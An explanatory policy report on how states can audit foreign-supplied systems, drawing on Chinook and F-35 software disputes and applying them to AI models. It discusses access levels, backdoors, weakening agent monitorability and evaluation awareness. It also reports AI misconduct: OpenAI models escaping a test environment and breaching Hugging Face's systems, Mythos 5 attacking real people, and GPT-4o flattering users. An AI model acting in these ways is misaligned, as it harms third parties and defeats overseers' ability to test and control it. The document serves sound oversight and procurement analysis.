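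In 2004 the ministry chose a plan to make the eight Chinooks fit for special forces, then spent years negotiating it. In 2007, short of helicopters in Afghanistan, it dropped the plan and decided to convert them to the simpler standard of its existing fleet. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 Helicopters* (2008) puts the total cost at about £422 million. Meanwhile, according to UK Parliament's *Report on MoD’s Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), troops in Afghanistan made more dangerous journeys by road, and crews flew older Chinooks with a bolt-on night-flying kit that made them harder to handle.

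Parliament's Public Accounts Committee blamed the contract and told the ministry to make access to software a clear requirement in future ones. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth* (2009), the ministry promised not to sign a contract until it had arranged access to essential source code or found another way to prove safety. It also promised to take any refusal of access into account when choosing between bidders. A ministry buying an AI model could adopt the same rules.

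The rule might not have saved the Mk3. By 2004 one of the main avionics contractors had offered access to some of its software data, but the National Audit Office warned that the analysis would be slow, expensive and possibly fruitless, because the old code did not suit the techniques for checking it. So a buyer should secure the right to inspect when it buys the system, but it also needs a system that inspectors can understand. AI models are harder to understand than avionics software, because no engineer has written out their behaviour.

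The six Chinooks that the British ministry left at the ordinary standard, without the hybrid cockpit, flew without trouble. A ministry that connects an AI model to its own databases and gives it its own instructions creates a one-off system, much like the hybrid cockpit, and test results from the supplier or an ally may not cover it. After the Mk3, the British ministry began to accept other countries' safety evidence, but only where the foreign certifier had shown its competence and the British safety case dealt with differences in use.

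The flight limits are also worth copying. Pilots could fly the Mk3 where they could check their position without relying on its software, but not in cloud. A Home Office caseworker who can compare an AI summary with the interview transcript has a similar independent check. When a model closes thousands of security alerts overnight and nobody looks at them afterwards, there is no such check.

### What an auditor learns at each level of access

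Governments, AI companies and independent testers have not agreed on what counts as sufficient access to a model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, notes that the EU's code of practice for AI companies asks for "appropriate access" without defining it, and that some security researchers given special access by companies are unsure exactly what kind they have. An official who writes "reasonable testing rights" into a contract will face the same ambiguity, so it helps to know what each kind of access can reveal.

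Any customer can send the model inputs and grade its answers. A ministry with only this access can test the model on its own past cases, which will reveal common errors such as wrong dates in summaries or worse results in some languages. It can also test how easily users get round the safeguards. But it can't learn much about what the model could do without them, because a tester who gets a refusal doesn't know whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyber-attacks, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

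OpenAI also sets a stricter boundary for accounts it considers higher-risk. A government tester who sends hundreds of attack requests from one account might well be put in that group, and would then be testing a more cautious service than ordinary users get.

The supplier can let the auditor query a version of the model without some or all of its filters and refusals. The auditor can then measure what the model is able to do, and therefore what an attacker could do with it after stealing it or defeating its protections. The auditor can't learn from this version how well the protections work in the product the ministry will use, so a thorough audit tests both versions.

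Neither kind of querying is likely to find a well-made backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. Someone with access to the training process could plant one, or an outsider could introduce one by tampering with the training data. If the trigger is a string of 12 random letters and digits, there are 36¹², or about 4.7 billion billion, possible strings, and a tester trying a million a second would need about 150,000 years to try them all. Testers are more likely to hit a more ordinary trigger by accident, such as the name of a ministry or a date, which is one more reason to test on the state's own documents.

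**Logs and version records.** Logs of what the model did in real use, combined with records of which version was running, expose unannounced changes and let investigators reconstruct a failure. For example, version records would show which model has written the Home Office's asylum summaries since October. The supplier can make such records harder to falsify by adding a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number. A customer using an API cannot compute the fingerprint, so an independent party has to check it where the weights are stored.

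Logs matter most for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by taking actions on a computer. The usual practice is to have a second model read the agent's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them, as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. That article is from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent misbehaving are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. A ministry that relies on reading logs should expect them to become less informative with newer models. Logs also can't reveal a fault before it occurs.

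**Internal activations and weights.** Activations are the numbers a model computes while it works on a particular input. Researchers have tools that turn some of them into readable descriptions, so an auditor may find a consideration that influenced an answer but doesn't appear in the model's written output. With the weights as well, the auditor can run as many tests as its computers allow, alter parts of the model to see what changes, and keep its test questions from the supplier. The tools are incomplete, and no known method is certain to find every backdoor in a large model. Searching the weights and finding no backdoor is better evidence than finding none through queries alone, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

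**Training data and records** show where the data came from, who could change it, whether it included the auditor's test questions, and what went wrong with earlier versions of the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and the company's internal use among its sources of evidence, alongside fixed tests and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. An outside tester who receives only the finished model cannot examine the results of that monitoring.

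Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses a real case to argue that outside evaluators should work inside the developer. In July 2026 several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, obtained credentials, found an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Apollo, which tests AI models for developers, points out that the behaviour arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually see a model. It adds that testing the finished model cannot reveal risks that depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion, since it is working to become the kind of resident evaluator it recommends, but its point about timing holds regardless.

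Records of how the supplier built a model are poor evidence of what it will do in a ministry. They are also unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because whoever planted it probably would not have documented it.

| Fault | Least access that gives a fair chance of finding it | How it can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors on the ministry's own cases | Queries | The test cases are easier than the real ones |
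| Dangerous ability behind refusals | Queries with safeguards off | The testers give the model poor tools or too little time |
| Unannounced change of model | Version records | The supplier logs the product name and omits the exact version |
| Different behaviour when the model suspects a test | Activations | The tools misread or miss the relevant numbers |
| Test questions included in the training data | Training data | The data holds a paraphrase or a translation |
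| Backdoor with an obscure trigger | Weights and training records together | The search misses the trigger and the records omit it |

### What a foreign government has been able to test

The work of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how far a government can get in testing another country's closed models. With advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency, AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through a security review, and the network contained no deliberate way in. The tests measured whether a model could find and exploit a route by itself.

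The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into a network without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. No model had completed AISI's attack on a small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

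This result may not predict what would happen to a real company, because a setup error gave the models a head start and no security staff were watching the network. AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would meet refusals that the testers did not. Still, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network was much harder than the one first compromised in April, and that Britain's cyber-defence agency responded to the result by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

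AISI chose the question, built the network and scored the runs, so Britain did not have to rely on OpenAI's claims about the models' ability to attack. Few deploying states have that power to audit. But the tests depended on OpenAI's consent, because only the company could provide its closed models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The access suited a test for dangerous abilities, which requires queries with safeguards off and plenty of computing time but not the training records. Success in Zero Energy is weak evidence that the same model is reliable enough to defend a ministry's network.

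OpenAI's consent depended on Washington's. The export order that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 barred "any foreign national" from its newest models, which, read literally, includes the staff of an allied testing body. AISI was running one of those models, Mythos 5, in its own tests in July, so any interruption was short. RUSI also describes an executive order from the same month that gives the US government a preview of models above a classified threshold before any other partner. How soon AISI gets access depends on decisions it can't see, although legal powers to demand access, such as the EU's, leave a state somewhat less exposed.

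### How many clean tests are enough

A dozen successful runs are good evidence that a model can do something, but it takes far more runs to show that it will not. Any official can work out how many with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a model fails in a proportion p of cases. A single trial comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on p with 95 per cent confidence, look for the failure rate at which a perfect run would happen only one time in twenty:

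(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, to two decimal places. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If a ministry runs 300 trials without a failure, it can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may still be too high. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a year would fail a hundred times, which is tolerable for a tool that drafts letters but probably not for one that can shut down part of a hospital's network. If the model fails once during the test, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the ministry needs some 47,000 trials to make the same claim. If the supplier fixes the fault and delivers a changed model, the ministry has to start the trials again.

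By the same equation, AISI's 12 successes in 12 runs imply a success rate above 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A ministry that ran 12 trials of a defensive agent and saw no failures could conclude, with the same confidence, only that the agent fails less than 22 per cent of the time.

Whether 30,000 trials are practical depends on the task. A computer can put 30,000 short questions to a model in a day or so, but if a person needs ten minutes to grade each answer, the grading takes 5,000 hours, or a year's work for three people. A second model can grade faster but will make its own mistakes. If it misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. Long tasks also require much more machine time. If each run took as long as the quickest Zero Energy run, 30,000 runs would take 18 years one after another, and at $50 each they would cost $1.5 million.

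The formula depends on several assumptions, and ministries will often break them without noticing:

- The trials must be independent. Thirty thousand rewordings of 100 cases are worth little more than 100 cases, which would put the limit near 3 per cent.
- The test cases must resemble real use in kind and proportion. If nobody tests handwritten documents and a tenth of real documents are handwritten, a clean result puts no limit on failures in that tenth.
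- Nobody may be choosing the inputs in order to cause a failure. A fault that appears once in a million random inputs appears every time for an attacker who has found it, so the formula offers no comfort about backdoors.
- The grader must recognise a failure on sight. A fluent summary with one omitted sentence can pass.
- The model must behave in the test as it does at work.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that in the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, the model never achieved the most severe result, making the target computer run code of the attacker's choosing, on any of 41 tasks. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. Zero successes in 41 would put Kimi K3's success rate below about 7 per cent if the tasks were a random sample of all software flaws. Every task concerned a flaw in one program, the V8 engine, so a defender whose network runs other software should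 not rely on that figure.

### When the model suspects a test

The assumption that a model behaves the same in tests as in deployment has become the hardest to defend, because newer models recognise tests more often. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass every test and still fail in deployment.

Suppose a model identifies 90 per cent of trials as possible tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. Of 30,000 clean trials, 27,000 would then provide no evidence of how it behaves in real use. The other 3,000 could rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000, and even that assumes they are typical of real work.

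That example is deliberately harsh, since a model may suspect a test without acting differently. Anthropic has tried to count the cases where suspicion changes behaviour. Its investigators reviewed transcripts from automated audits using tools that read the model's activations, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The company's Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier Claude models. If 43 per cent of trials were worthless, 30,000 clean trials would give a limit of about 1 in 5,700.

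These results come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post commenting on Anthropic's published safety report. In it, cheema objects that Anthropic gives hardly any estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the change in the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair and matters a good deal to a deploying state, because a ministry can't correct its own failure rate without knowing the size of the effect, which it can't measure itself unless it has access to activations.

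The direction of the effect is uncertain because a model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

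Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought no real people were involved. A supplier might argue that such behaviour does not count, but the July incident supports the recommendation, because the model made that assumption about people who were real.

A ministry that can only query a model can still make its tests harder for the model to detect. It can build them from real past cases, run them through the software that staff use, and avoid the tidy dilemmas that give a test away. It can also prepare two versions of each case, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and compare the failure rates. A large difference would show that the model's published test results are a poor guide to how it behaves in the ministry's work. A small difference is weaker evidence that they are a good guide, because the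 model may have detected the test in both versions.

### Suppliers' reasons for limiting access, and the replies

Suppliers worry most about theft, because nobody can recall a leaked copy of the weights, and a hostile state may gain a model with no safeguards. The usual response is to have the auditor work on the supplier's machines, in a room without outside connections. The auditor runs agreed tests there and leaves with results that both sides have checked. This gives the auditor access to activations and weights without creating a second copy.

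Testing a model with its safeguards off also risks misuse and accidents, even when the tester doesn't have the weights. Even the AI Security Institute (AISI), a specialist body with government backing, lost control of agents in July after giving them internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September. A supplier can reasonably ask a less experienced ministry to show similar controls before handing over a model without safeguards.

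But suppliers cannot argue that only their own premises are safe. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from OpenAI's own test environment. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment, and an organisation can have good containment on its own systems even if it has no frontier model. On that view, the supplier should judge an auditor by its isolation and monitoring, and the auditor should be free to ask about the supplier's.

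Protecting trade secrets is the strongest reason for withholding training records, since a rival could use the records to build a better model. Auditors seldom need all the records. For example, a ministry can check whether its test questions were in the training data by having the supplier run the search while an inspector watches, and learn only the result. The contract can reserve wider access for an investigation after a serious failure. Companies also fear that an inspecting agency will use what it finds against them, and RUSI reports that they are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. A deploying state can ease that fear by separating the staff who test from those who impose penalties, though it should not promise to ignore a danger its testers find.

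The state has secrets to protect as well. Test cases for a military or cyber-defence model may reveal how a network is built or what its defenders can't detect, and an auditor using an API sends every one of them to the supplier's servers. A sealed copy on the state's own premises, like those Singapore's agencies have, avoids this. The auditor might also avoid it by bringing encrypted test cases to the supplier's site and deleting the logs before leaving, if the supplier agrees.

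Apollo Research proposes going further, with evaluators who work inside the company throughout development and see what employees see. This is the only proposal of its kind discussed here that would catch problems before the model is finished. But the evaluators would depend on the company for desks, accounts and introductions, so they would need the right to publish or report to their own government without its approval. A company also can't host an inspector from every country that uses its models, so most states would have to rely on another state's inspector and then check, as Britain did after the Mk3, whether the evidence covers their own use.

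A supplier cannot guarantee foreign inspectors access at its own site, because its home government can block it. The American order of 12 June covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A British or German inspector in Anthropic's office would have lost access that day along with everyone abroad. A state that negotiates for on-site inspection therefore needs the home government's written authorisation for its named inspectors, as well as the supplier's promise to let them in.

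## Accepting and testing the supplier's software updates

An audit covers only the version that was tested. When the supplier installs an update, the state is running a different system, and the old results may no longer hold. In the spring of 2024, for example, testers of the American F-35 fighter reported four defects of the most serious category in a new software version, many of them in functions that had worked in earlier versions, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). The programme had planned three test builds of that version but went through at least ten.

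A state can keep its audit valid if it controls when updates are installed and has time to test them first. Foreign F-35 operators have limited control because their aircraft depend on a network that connects them to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

### What flows through the F-35's logistics network

The network is called the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS). According to the trade newspaper Defense News, air forces use it to plan and debrief missions, order spare parts and guide mechanics through repairs. Each squadron has its own server, which connects to a national hub. The hub connects through a central unit to Lockheed Martin's worldwide support system.

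Operators send out a great deal of data. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, lists readings from the aircraft's health sensors, training records and flight logs. The War Zone, a defence news site, reports that ALIS also handles the data ground crews extract after a sortie, which can include the flight path, video and radar positions. Lockheed Martin and the US-run F-35 Joint Program Office use the maintenance data to find parts that wear out early. In return, operators get software patches, spare parts and mission data, the files the aircraft uses to recognise threats.

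All of that stops if someone cuts the link. There is no public information on how long a squadron could keep flying afterwards. Testers disconnected squadron servers from the flight line in August 2023 and from the national hub in the summer of 2024, but they were still analysing the results when DOT&E reported. The War Zone judged in 2018 that maintenance could become difficult or even impossible without the link. At that time only Israel had won the right to operate its F-35s independently of ALIS and to add its own software.

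The Pentagon is replacing ALIS with ODIN, the Operational Data Integrated Network. The programme office first planned to move the old software to new hardware in one step, but now plans to move it piece by piece, with a release every six months. Each release takes 18 months to develop, so about three are in development at any time. The second release was meant to work better when disconnected. ODIN keeps the national hub, though, and Lockheed Martin remains the supplier. GovCon Wire reported a $250 million contract change for the logistics system in 2026.

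### National controls on the data

Partner countries objected to the outward flow of data for years. Australia's defence ministry reviewed the security of ALIS data in 2013, but the Pentagon did not recognise the problem as a defect until December 2016, when it placed the defect in the most serious category. According to official documents that Defense News obtained in 2019, at least two countries had threatened to leave the programme or stop sending data. The documents do not name the countries, and the programme's head, Vice Admiral Mat Winter, said no partner had ever told him this.

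On 17 August 2018 the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin a $26 million contract for a remedy, a system with which partners could "review and block messages". According to the official notice, reprinted in *Local Navy Contract Awards* (2018), the partners were to pay 21 per cent and the US services the rest, but The War Zone reported that the partners had paid for everything. By mid-2019 Norway, Israel, Britain and Italy had the controls.

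A country that blocks its data from reaching Lockheed Martin leaves the company with less information for diagnosing faults, so the country's air force may need extra inspections and wait longer for parts. A ministry that forbids an AI supplier to keep its logs faces a similar trade-off, because the supplier's engineers cannot investigate failures they do not see.

According to the same documents, the partners thought it critical to inspect information "coming into and leaving their country", but the 2018 contract dealt only with data going out. It gave no foreign air force a way to examine what a patch from Lockheed Martin would do to its aircraft.

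### A year of refused deliveries

The strongest check any F-35 buyer has used is to refuse the aircraft. In July 2023, Lockheed Martin was due to start delivering jets with TR-3, an upgrade that includes new processors, memory and cockpit displays. The software did not work properly on the new hardware, so the US services refused delivery for a year. Lockheed Martin kept building jets and parked the finished ones.

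By refusing the jets, the services got a more stable but less capable aircraft. To make the software stable, developers disabled combat functions that older F-35s had. In July 2024 the services agreed to accept jets in that state, and the first two went to the US Air Force for training. DOT&E did not expect dedicated operational tests of the upgraded aircraft until mid to late fiscal year 2026, about two years after deliveries began. The Pentagon had also weakened its position in March 2024 by approving full-rate production while it was still refusing the jets.

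Foreign customers probably could not have achieved as much alone. In some years they buy most of the aircraft. The defence publisher Janes reports that 79 of the 148 aircraft in one later batch were for them. But the US defence department awarded the contract for that batch, and Lockheed Martin (2025) describes it as an agreement with the US-run programme office. The July 2024 settlement was also between that office, the US services and the company. If a country with two dozen jets on order had refused delivery while the US was accepting its own, Lockheed Martin would have had little reason to hurry, and the country would have been short of fighters.

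Britain and Australia gained better access to testing when their test teams joined the American one during fiscal year 2024. In February 2024 the combined team halted testing of another software version because it was unstable and had two critical defects. Foreign officers on that team help produce the verdict that the largest customer relies on. The equivalent for AI would be for a ministry's engineers to take part in the tests that the supplier's government runs before a model is released.

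### What can change behind a model's name

A ministry that rents a model cannot refuse an update, since the supplier installs it on its own servers. The ministry can see when a new version appears under a new name, but it may not see other changes. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind each model identifier never change, but it can still change the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen them, and the sampling logic that picks each next word from the model's probabilities. Anthropic says such a change is the most likely cause if a stable model starts behaving differently.

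Google Cloud offers "auto-updated" names for its Gemini models that always point to the latest stable version, so the weights behind a name can change. A developer who uses such a name in a ministry's software accepts every future update in advance, perhaps without telling anyone.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how much a product can change while its name and weights stay the same. The company released it on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that sent suspicious requests to a weaker model, then withdrew it three days later because of a US export order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier. In more than 99 per cent of cases, this classifier blocked the technique that had alarmed the US government, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When it flagged a request, the user received a notice and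 the older Claude Opus 4.8 handled the request.

The next change, by contrast, loosened a restriction. At launch Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. On 7 August the company retrained the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a fall of about 85 per cent in biology requests sent to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

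A network-defence team that tested Fable 5 on 10 June would therefore have had Opus 4.8 doing some of its debugging in July, quite possibly without having tested that model. A health ministry that rejected Fable 5 in June might have found it useful in August. Anthropic announced both changes and had said at launch that it would keep refining the safeguards. Its *Claude Fable 5* page points developers to a setting for choosing which model takes over. A ministry should use that setting, test the second model as thoroughly as the first, and record which model produced each answer.

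Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5 less effective when users asked for help with building frontier models, without telling them. According to its safety document for the model, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), it would do this by rewriting the request, steering the model's internal activations or applying a small extra round of training. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led the company's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limits on AI development would also hold back people who build AI for research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease (Fortune, 2026). After a wider outcry, Anthropic promised on 11 June to make these limits visible and apologised (Willison, 2026). It had expected them to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic and fewer than one organisation in a thousand, but a national AI laboratory is the kind of organisation that would ask for such help.

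A supplier may miss the effect of its own update. In an older case, from April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o in ChatGPT without announcing it beforehand, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version had done well in standard tests and that trial users had liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and the company went ahead. Two days after completing the rollout, it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. OpenAI had made five major updates under the same name in the year before this one. Developers using OpenAI's API can request a dated version, which is a good reason for a ministry not to build casework around a chat app.

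A ministry can catch the cruder changes itself by sending the model the same 500 harmless requests every day. If a new filter raises the refusal rate from its usual 2 per cent to 6 per cent, refusals go from about 10 to about 30, far more than chance would explain. This method would not have caught Anthropic's hidden limits. They affected 0.03 per cent of traffic, so a random sample of 500 requests would contain 0.15 affected ones on average, and the model would have answered those badly instead of refusing them.

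### Suppliers' terms on notice and pinning

A customer can pin a model version only until the supplier retires it, and standard terms differ widely on how much warning the customer gets. The table draws on the published policies of the two developers, Anthropic (*Model deprecations*) and OpenAI (its equivalent), and of two cloud hosts, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon's current rules are in AWS's *Model lifecycle*.

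| Seller | Normal notice | Shorter notice | Staying on after the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platform | At least 60 days | None stated | None offered |
| OpenAI's own platform | 6 months; 3 for specialised versions | Safety or compliance concerns; about 2 weeks for previews | Sometimes, on dedicated capacity |
| Microsoft's commercial cloud | Date set at launch, normally 18 months ahead; reminder at least 60 days before | Security or compliance problems | No extensions |
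| Amazon's Bedrock, models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | OpenAI's exceptions apply to GPT-6.1 Sol | Only by private arrangement with the developer |

Anthropic tends to give the minimum notice. It gave 60 to 62 days for the five models whose retirement it announced between April and November 2026. OpenAI gave six months for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and did not explain why those two got less notice than its general rule provides. A model's retirement date also depends on who sells it. GPT-4o stays on OpenAI's own platform until 14 January 2027, three and a half months after its last day with Microsoft, the Home Office's host.

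Under Amazon's rules, once a model's retirement has been announced, a customer who leaves it unused for 15 days may lose access early. This is a risk for a ministry that keeps an older model in reserve.

Notice is also less useful if the customer can't test the replacement before the switch. On 31 March 2026 Microsoft retired two GPT-4o versions and moved standard customers in eight regions, one of them in Sweden, to GPT-5.1. Until that day it had not offered GPT-5.1 in those regions on standard accounts, which keep processing within the region. A customer with a standard account would have had to test the new model on another kind of account, possibly without its confidential documents. In its cloud for US public bodies, Microsoft gives 60 days' notice but makes the old and new models available together for only about 30 days. Officials comparing contracts should count the days on which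 they can run both versions on their own data.

### Testing time against waiting time

Suppose a supplier changes its system every 30 days and a state needs 20 days to test each change. Without pinning, each new version goes into service as soon as it arrives, so the state runs a version it has not finished testing for 20 days in every 30, or two-thirds of the time.

With pinning, the state stays on the old version until day 20 and never runs an untested one, but it gets every improvement 20 days late.

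If testing takes T days and updates come every U days, a state without pinning runs an untested version for a share T/U of the time, which reaches 100 per cent when T equals U. With updates every 30 days, a state that needs 45 days for testing would never run a tested version. With pinning, it could test every second update, and the version it used would be between 45 and 105 days old.

A 30-day interval between updates is realistic if filter changes count as updates, since Anthropic announced two changes to Fable 5's filters in the model's first 59 days. Allowing 20 days for testing is optimistic, because the 30,000-case test described earlier needed 5,000 hours of human grading, which would take about fifty people working full time to finish in that period. Pinning Fable 5 would not have prevented the filter changes, because Anthropic's guarantee covers the weights but not the filters.

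Early access would remove both drawbacks. If the state received each version 20 days before release, it would finish testing on the day the update went live. In June 2026, Anthropic promised designated US government partners expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards. A foreign ministry should ask for the same early access to both the model and its filters.

Without early access, the state has to estimate how much delaying a fix could cost it. Suppose a ministry expects one update in 50 to break something, at a cost of £1 million. If its tests caught every such fault, waiting for them would save £20,000 per update on average. But if an update closes a security hole, attackers might have a 1 in 100 chance of using that hole within 20 days to do £10 million of damage. Waiting that long would cost £100,000 on average, so the ministry should install the fix at once. Waiting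 will usually be the better choice for a tool that drafts letters, but often not for one that guards a network.

A contract can set different rules for ordinary updates and urgent fixes. The state installs ordinary updates only after the full test. It installs urgent fixes after a day of testing the most important cases, while the full test continues, and keeps the right to go back to the previous version. This arrangement has a weakness, because the supplier decides what is urgent and may bundle other changes with the fix. The contract should therefore require the supplier to deliver security fixes separately.

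Even an isolated fix can leave the customer worse off. Fable 5's July classifier protected outsiders from people who might misuse the model. A ministry's vetted analysts gained little from it and lost some help with debugging, but the ministry could hardly have refused it, because Anthropic built the classifier with the US government while the export order was in force. A ministry has much less reason to hold back a fix that stops the model from obeying instructions hidden in an incoming email, because that fix protects the ministry itself.

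States that install updates themselves, as they can with a sealed copy on their own premises, often take far longer than 20 days. The US programme began installing the last planned version of ALIS, which dealt with critical security problems, in June 2024 and expected to reach the last units between July and November 2025, at least 13 months later. Even the Pentagon struggles to test updates quickly enough. DOT&E warned that F-35 updates were coming too fast for its cyber testers, and that some functions would enter service without full security tests until the department had more testers.

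## Changing the system without the supplier

A state that tests each update can reject a change it does not want. Sooner or later it will also want a change the supplier has not made, perhaps because an enemy fields a new radar or a model keeps misreading one kind of document. It can then wait for the supplier or try to make the change itself.

How much an F-35 operator can change depends on the part of the aircraft. The mission data on enemy threats is the easiest part to change, and several foreign governments write their own. Adding national equipment or software alongside Lockheed Martin's is harder, and only Israel appears to have won the right to install its own software. The core source code, which combines the sensor readings and runs the weapons, remains under American control.

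### Britain's demand for the source code

Britain asked for the source code from an unusually strong position. *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2010), a Cranfield University paper, notes that Britain was the only partner in the programme's top tier and that a British company, BAE Systems, was the largest subcontractor. Britain also planned to buy 150 jets at $104 million each, more than $15 billion in total. AFP's *Bush Blair resolve dispute over Joint Strike Fighter* (2006) reports that Britain had been preparing to pull out. Without the code, fixing a weakness discovered in combat could mean waiting for a slot in another country's software schedule. According to FlightGlobal, Britain particularly wanted to be able to make urgent upgrades based on operating experience.

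On 26 May 2006 George W. Bush and Tony Blair announced a settlement under which Britain would be able to operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the aircraft, and so keep "operational sovereignty" over it (White House, *Joint Statement by President Bush and Prime Minister Blair*, 2006). The statement did not mention source code and left the details to later talks. In December Britain's procurement minister, Lord Drayson, signed up to the next phase of the programme, saying he had received the necessary assurances on technology. FlightGlobal understood operational sovereignty to include modifying the aircraft to meet national requirements.

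Three years later the United States decided not to give anyone the source code. "That includes everybody", said the programme's head of international affairs, according to a report to Congress quoted by Moore and colleagues. An American facility would develop the software, incorporate any changes and send new versions to every operator. The British defence ministry replied that it had the data it needed at that stage and was confident it would get the rest.

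Moore and colleagues write that Washington had reopened a question the two leaders had resolved. The 2006 statement may also mean that Britain accepted a promise about results without securing the means to achieve them. Britain still has to wait for Lockheed Martin to add a weapon. In 2025 the National Audit Office reported that the jets would not have the British Spear 3 missile until the early 2030s.

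An AI contract that promises "sovereign control" of a model has the same weakness. A ministry would do better to ask which files it may edit, whose tools it would use, how quickly it could make changes, and who has to approve them.

### The laboratory in Florida

Britain shares a laboratory for F-35 mission data with Australia and Canada at Eglin in Florida. Jennings's *Lockheed Martin to upgrade F-35 mission data lab* reports that the laboratory's staff develop, verify and validate the data files. For example, they might receive intelligence about a radar that a potential enemy has just put into service. They describe its signals in the format the aircraft reads, check that the file is correctly built, and use a test line to see whether the jet's systems would identify the radar and respond as intended. Squadrons then load the finished data through the ALIS or ODIN network.

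The three governments decide what goes into their files. A company official told Jennings that this lets them reprogramme the jets quickly for sovereign missions, which is probably true for a new radar of a familiar type. But the laboratory is in the United States, and its test line and tools came with the first phase of the project. Under a later contract worth $106.94 million, Lockheed Martin is bringing it to full capability by December 2029 and preparing it for Block 4, a major upgrade of the jet. The three countries need the supplier to update the laboratory when the core software changes.

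The files can also describe only what the core software can read. If a new radar behaves in a way the format has no field for, the laboratory must ask Lockheed Martin for help.

Trevithick (2026) writes in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* that the Netherlands and some other countries have gone further to keep their data private, walling off parts of their reprogramming work from the other users. That work still takes place in the United States, overseen by the American military and Lockheed Martin, so walling it off does not give the Dutch a laboratory they could keep using after a serious quarrel with Washington.

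### Israel's exception

Israel can install its own software on its version of the jet, the F-35I, and operate the aircraft outside ALIS and ODIN. It can also do the heaviest maintenance in its own depots. Trevithick knows of no other country that has negotiated this much freedom over its software and network.

Israel based its case on the kind of war it expected. In 2016 Israeli officers told Defense News that the central logistics network was efficient but suited countries that did not have missiles falling on them. An air force under missile attack may have no safe way to send an engine abroad for repair, and may have to respond to a new air-defence system in days.

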